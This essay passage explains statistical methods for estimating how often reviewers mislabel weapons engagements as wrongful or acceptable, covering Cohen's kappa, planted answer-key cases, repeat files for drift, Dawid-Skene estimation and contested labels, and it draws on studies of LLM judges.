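When two reviewers label the same 1,000 files, organizers can measure how often the reviewers agree without knowing any correct answers. The agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that the labels are correct, though organizers may be tempted to publish it as proof of quality.

| | Second reviewer: wrongful | Second reviewer: not wrongful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
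| First reviewer: wrongful | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| First reviewer: not wrongful | 10 | 975 | 985 |

The two reviewers agree on 980 files, or 98%. But two people who each condemned 15 files at random would agree on about 97%, because they would both clear almost everything. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, adjusts for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. Here kappa is (0.980 − 0.970) ÷ (1 − 0.970), or 0.32 using unrounded inputs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

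The problem with kappa is that it depends on how common the event is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two veterinary specialists who examined dogs' eyes to decide which animals should breed. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they had approved nearly all the dogs. When the researchers altered the data to make approvals and rejections about equally common, without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

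Walter and Irwig (1988) make the same point in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* about reviewers whose error rates never change. Suppose two reviewers each have φ at 1% and θ at 10%, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa would be 0.80 if half the files they read were wrongful, 0.62 if they read only flagged files and 2.5% were wrongful, and 0.07 if they read every engagement and 0.1% were wrongful. Under a charter that required a kappa of at least 0.6, the same reviewers would therefore pass or fail depending on which files they read.

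Kappa can be negative even when agreement is high, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows. If two reviewers each labeled 10 of the same 1,000 files as failures but chose no file in common, they would agree on 98% of the files and have a kappa of −0.01.

The organizers should publish all four counts in the table and a separate agreement rate for each label. For "wrongful", Kowalska and colleagues' formula doubles the number of files that both reviewers labeled wrongful and divides it by the total number of "wrongful" labels the two reviewers gave. That is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. The equivalent figure for "not wrongful" is 99%. The reviewers mostly disagree about which shots were wrongful, even though each alone would report the same failure rate, 1.5%.

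As with DARPA's repeatability measure, a high score on any of these statistics would not show that the labels are correct.

### Planted cases and who settles them

Recent research on evaluating AI relies on known answers more than a weapons test can. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many from an AI judge to estimate how often a language model fails. It uses the human labels to set limits on the judge's plausible error rates, then finds the failure rate that best fits all the data within those limits. This reduced the squared error of the estimates by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to about 30% when the method also let error rates vary with the judge's confidence.

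In that work, the human answer counts as the truth. Lee and colleagues likewise assume that human reviewers agree or have already resolved their disagreements. In a weapons test, the human reviewers' own errors need measuring, so someone else has to supply the correct answers.

As in the qualifying round, the charter's drafters are the best choice, because they know what they meant. They could write scenes in which the answer follows directly from the standard, such as a shot at a man whose tripod was in clear view for four seconds. Each drafter should label every scene alone, and the organizers should keep only the scenes that all the drafters label the same way. The drafters and organizers should do this before the campaign, without anyone from the program office or the manufacturer.

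Letting one senior lawyer write the answer key would be a mistake. Walter and Irwig warn that treating a senior clinician as infallible biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planted files are wrongful, and the lawyer identifies them all but also labels ten acceptable ones wrongful. A reviewer who labeled every file correctly would then appear to have missed ten of 30 wrongful engagements, an error rate of 33%.

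When wrongful engagements are rare, most planted cases should be acceptable shots, because uncertainty about φ then affects the corrected rate much more than uncertainty about θ. Lee and colleagues suggest testing the judge on about ten cases of each kind, then choosing the mix that gives the narrowest interval. For flagged files with the error rates above, the best mix is about 13 acceptable shots to one wrongful one. Planting about 30 wrongful cases is still worthwhile, because reviewers who catch all 30 probably miss no more than 10% of such cases. Without evidence that reviewers catch most wrongful cases, finding none in a sample of unflagged files is only weak evidence that there are few.

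The planted cases should come from both the system's and the crews' recordings, and the organizers should calculate separate error rates for each, because using the same rates for both can reverse the comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example in which AI judges graded two language models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 when grading one model and 0.38 when grading the other, measured by 1 − φ − θ, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher there, with high confidence.

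A weapons panel could make the same error. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.8% for the crews and 0.5% for the system, and reviewers miss 10% of wrongful shots by either. Suppose also that φ is 1% for the system but only 0.5% for the crews, perhaps because some reviewers recognize the crews' footage and sympathize with them. The panel then reports 1.45% for the system and 1.22% for the crews. If the organizers correct both figures with the system's error rates, they get 0.50% for the system and 0.24% for the crews, so the crews appear to fail about half as often as the system when they actually fail more often.

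Fiedler also cites earlier work showing that a corrected estimate can, on average, be further from the truth than the raw one. The organizers should therefore publish the raw rate, the corrected rate and the planted-case results together.

The main weakness of planted cases is that they are clear. A panel that never mislabels them may still make many mistakes on hard files, such as one showing a dark bar at dusk, so the measured error rates are probably too low for those files. Planting borderline scenes would not solve this, because the drafters would not agree on the answers.

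### Repeat cases and drift

To check a reviewer's consistency, the coordinator can give them the same file again a few weeks later under a new case number. The reviewer may not recognize the file, because the campaign contains thousands of similar scenes.

Giving a reviewer the same file twice sets a minimum for their error rate without an answer key. If a reviewer gives opposite labels to 6% of the repeated files, one label in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the reviewer errs on at least 3% of the readings. The true rate may be much higher, since a reviewer can make the same mistake twice. Most randomly chosen files are easy to clear, so the coordinator should also repeat many files that the reviewer condemned or rated close to 50%.

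Repeats can also reveal drift, a gradual change in how strict a reviewer is. After hundreds of acceptable shots, a reviewer may start to clear files too quickly, or may condemn a mediocre shot because the others looked better. The coordinator could include the same 40 borderline files near the start and end of the campaign. If a reviewer condemns 12 of them the first time, and the same 12 plus eight others the second time, the difference is unlikely to be chance, because eight random changes would all go in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

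Shuffling the system's files together with the crews' protects the comparison between them from drift, but drift can still bias each failure rate. If the coordinator retrains a reviewer who has drifted, the reviewer's error rates will change again, so the organizers should calculate those error rates separately for the periods before and after the training. They should also have someone else review the files from the weeks when the reviewer's labels were changing.

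### Estimating errors without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. Their subject was medical records. For a panel, the method would work like this:

1. Start with a provisional probability that each engagement was wrongful, based on the majority vote.
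2. Use those probabilities to estimate the overall share of wrongful engagements and each reviewer's φ and θ.
3. Recalculate the probability for each engagement, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the figures stop changing.

The method needs at least three reviewers per file because, as Walter and Irwig explain, the votes must supply at least as many independent counts as there are unknowns. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns (two error rates each and the share of wrongful engagements) but only three counts. With three reviewers, there are seven of each. With five, there are 11 unknowns and 31 counts, and the extra counts can be used to test whether the method's assumptions fit the votes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also gives three as the minimum for people or models labeling data, if their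 mistakes are independent.

Walter and Irwig applied the method to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. The estimated false-positive rates were 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%, and the radiologists missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases. Treating the majority opinion as correct would have lowered the estimated miss rates to 15%, 25% and 16%, because true cases that most of the radiologists missed would have been counted as negative.

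These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points for the miss rates, even though about 90 of the men probably had the condition. A panel with eight wrongful engagements would learn almost nothing about θ this way, so the method is mainly useful for estimating φ.

The example panel already collects most of the votes it would need to measure its errors, because all five reviewers judge the disputed files and a random 5% of the agreed ones. The organizers would have to count each sampled agreed file 20 times, or the disputed files would make the reviewers look less accurate than they are. They should also use only the votes that reviewers cast before seeing one another's reasons.

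The assumption of independent mistakes is harder to satisfy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes three AI judges, two of which share training data and instructions and tend to make the same mistakes. The Dawid-Skene method treats their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence. The paper constructs a case where a method that assumes independence produces the wrong label even with the correct error rates for every judge.

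Two operators who took the same checkpoint course could cause the same problem. Suppose an engagement is equally likely to be wrongful or acceptable, the operators are each right 80% of the time, and the civilian-harm analyst is right 85% of the time. Both operators judge the engagement acceptable, and the analyst judges it wrongful. If the operators' errors are independent, the engagement is 74% likely to be acceptable. If the operators always agree, their two votes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability falls to 41%. Over many such files, the method would also rate the operators as reliable and the analyst as unreliable.

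The X-ray study has the same ambiguity. The second radiologist had the highest error rates, but Walter and Irwig note that that radiologist may have used different diagnostic criteria, or that the other two may have made the same mistakes as each other.

Planted cases can reduce the danger. *VGGSounder* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of video clips with sound for testing AI models, fixed the answers for a trusted set of labels before running the Dawid-Skene method on the rest. It also used that set to calculate each person's starting error rates. A weapons panel could do both with its planted files. But *VGGSounder* also assumed from the start that its in-house experts were reliable. A panel should not copy this, because it would give senior reviewers extra influence before anyone had tested them.

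### When there may be no true label

A philosopher might object that φ and θ have no meaning in contested cases. If well-informed reviewers still disagree about the shot at dusk, there may be no correct label. The Rogan-Gladen correction would then adjust the failure rate toward a true value that does not exist, and the Dawid-Skene method would treat a reasonable minority view as a mistake.

This objection holds for some cases but not all. A reviewer who clears a shot at a man with a plainly visible tripod has made an error under any reading of the charter. The organizers can therefore correct the rate of clear breaches for known errors and report the contested cases separately, without correction.

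For contested cases, panels can measure how opinion divides. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, treats disagreement as information. Kohli used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained some language models on the majority answer and others on the full split of opinion. The second group better predicted which pairs divided people. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.64 for that group and 0.49 for the first.

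Kohli also found that about ten opinions per pair were enough for most of the improvement in matching the overall split, but that identifying divisive pairs took 20 to 50. Kohli does not expect these exact numbers to apply to other tasks, but five reviewers are probably too few to measure disagreement about a single shot. If 60% of all qualified reviewers would condemn it, a randomly chosen panel of five would clear it about a third of the time. The organizers could ask 30 qualified people to judge 20 contested files, which would take about 300 hours, and publish the splits.

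Researchers can also run three tests without knowing the correct labels. They can check whether a reviewer judges the same file differently at different times, which would mean the reviewer's labels don't express a stable moral view. They can check whether a second panel reports a similar failure rate, and whether labels change with facts that should not matter, such as who fired.

Reviewers who disagree about the standard may also still agree on whether the system or the crews fail more often. Suppose every reviewer reads the same random selection of files from both. The strictest reviewer counts 1.2% of the system's engagements and 2.0% of the crews' as failures, while the most lenient counts 0.2% and 0.4%. Their failure rates for the system differ by a factor of six, but both find that the crews fail more often. If all five reviewers rank the system and the crews the same way, and the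 gaps are too large to be chance, a commander can rely on the ranking without deciding whose standard is right, unless the reviewers share a bias. If the reviewers' rankings differ, the organizers should report that the ranking depends on the standard.
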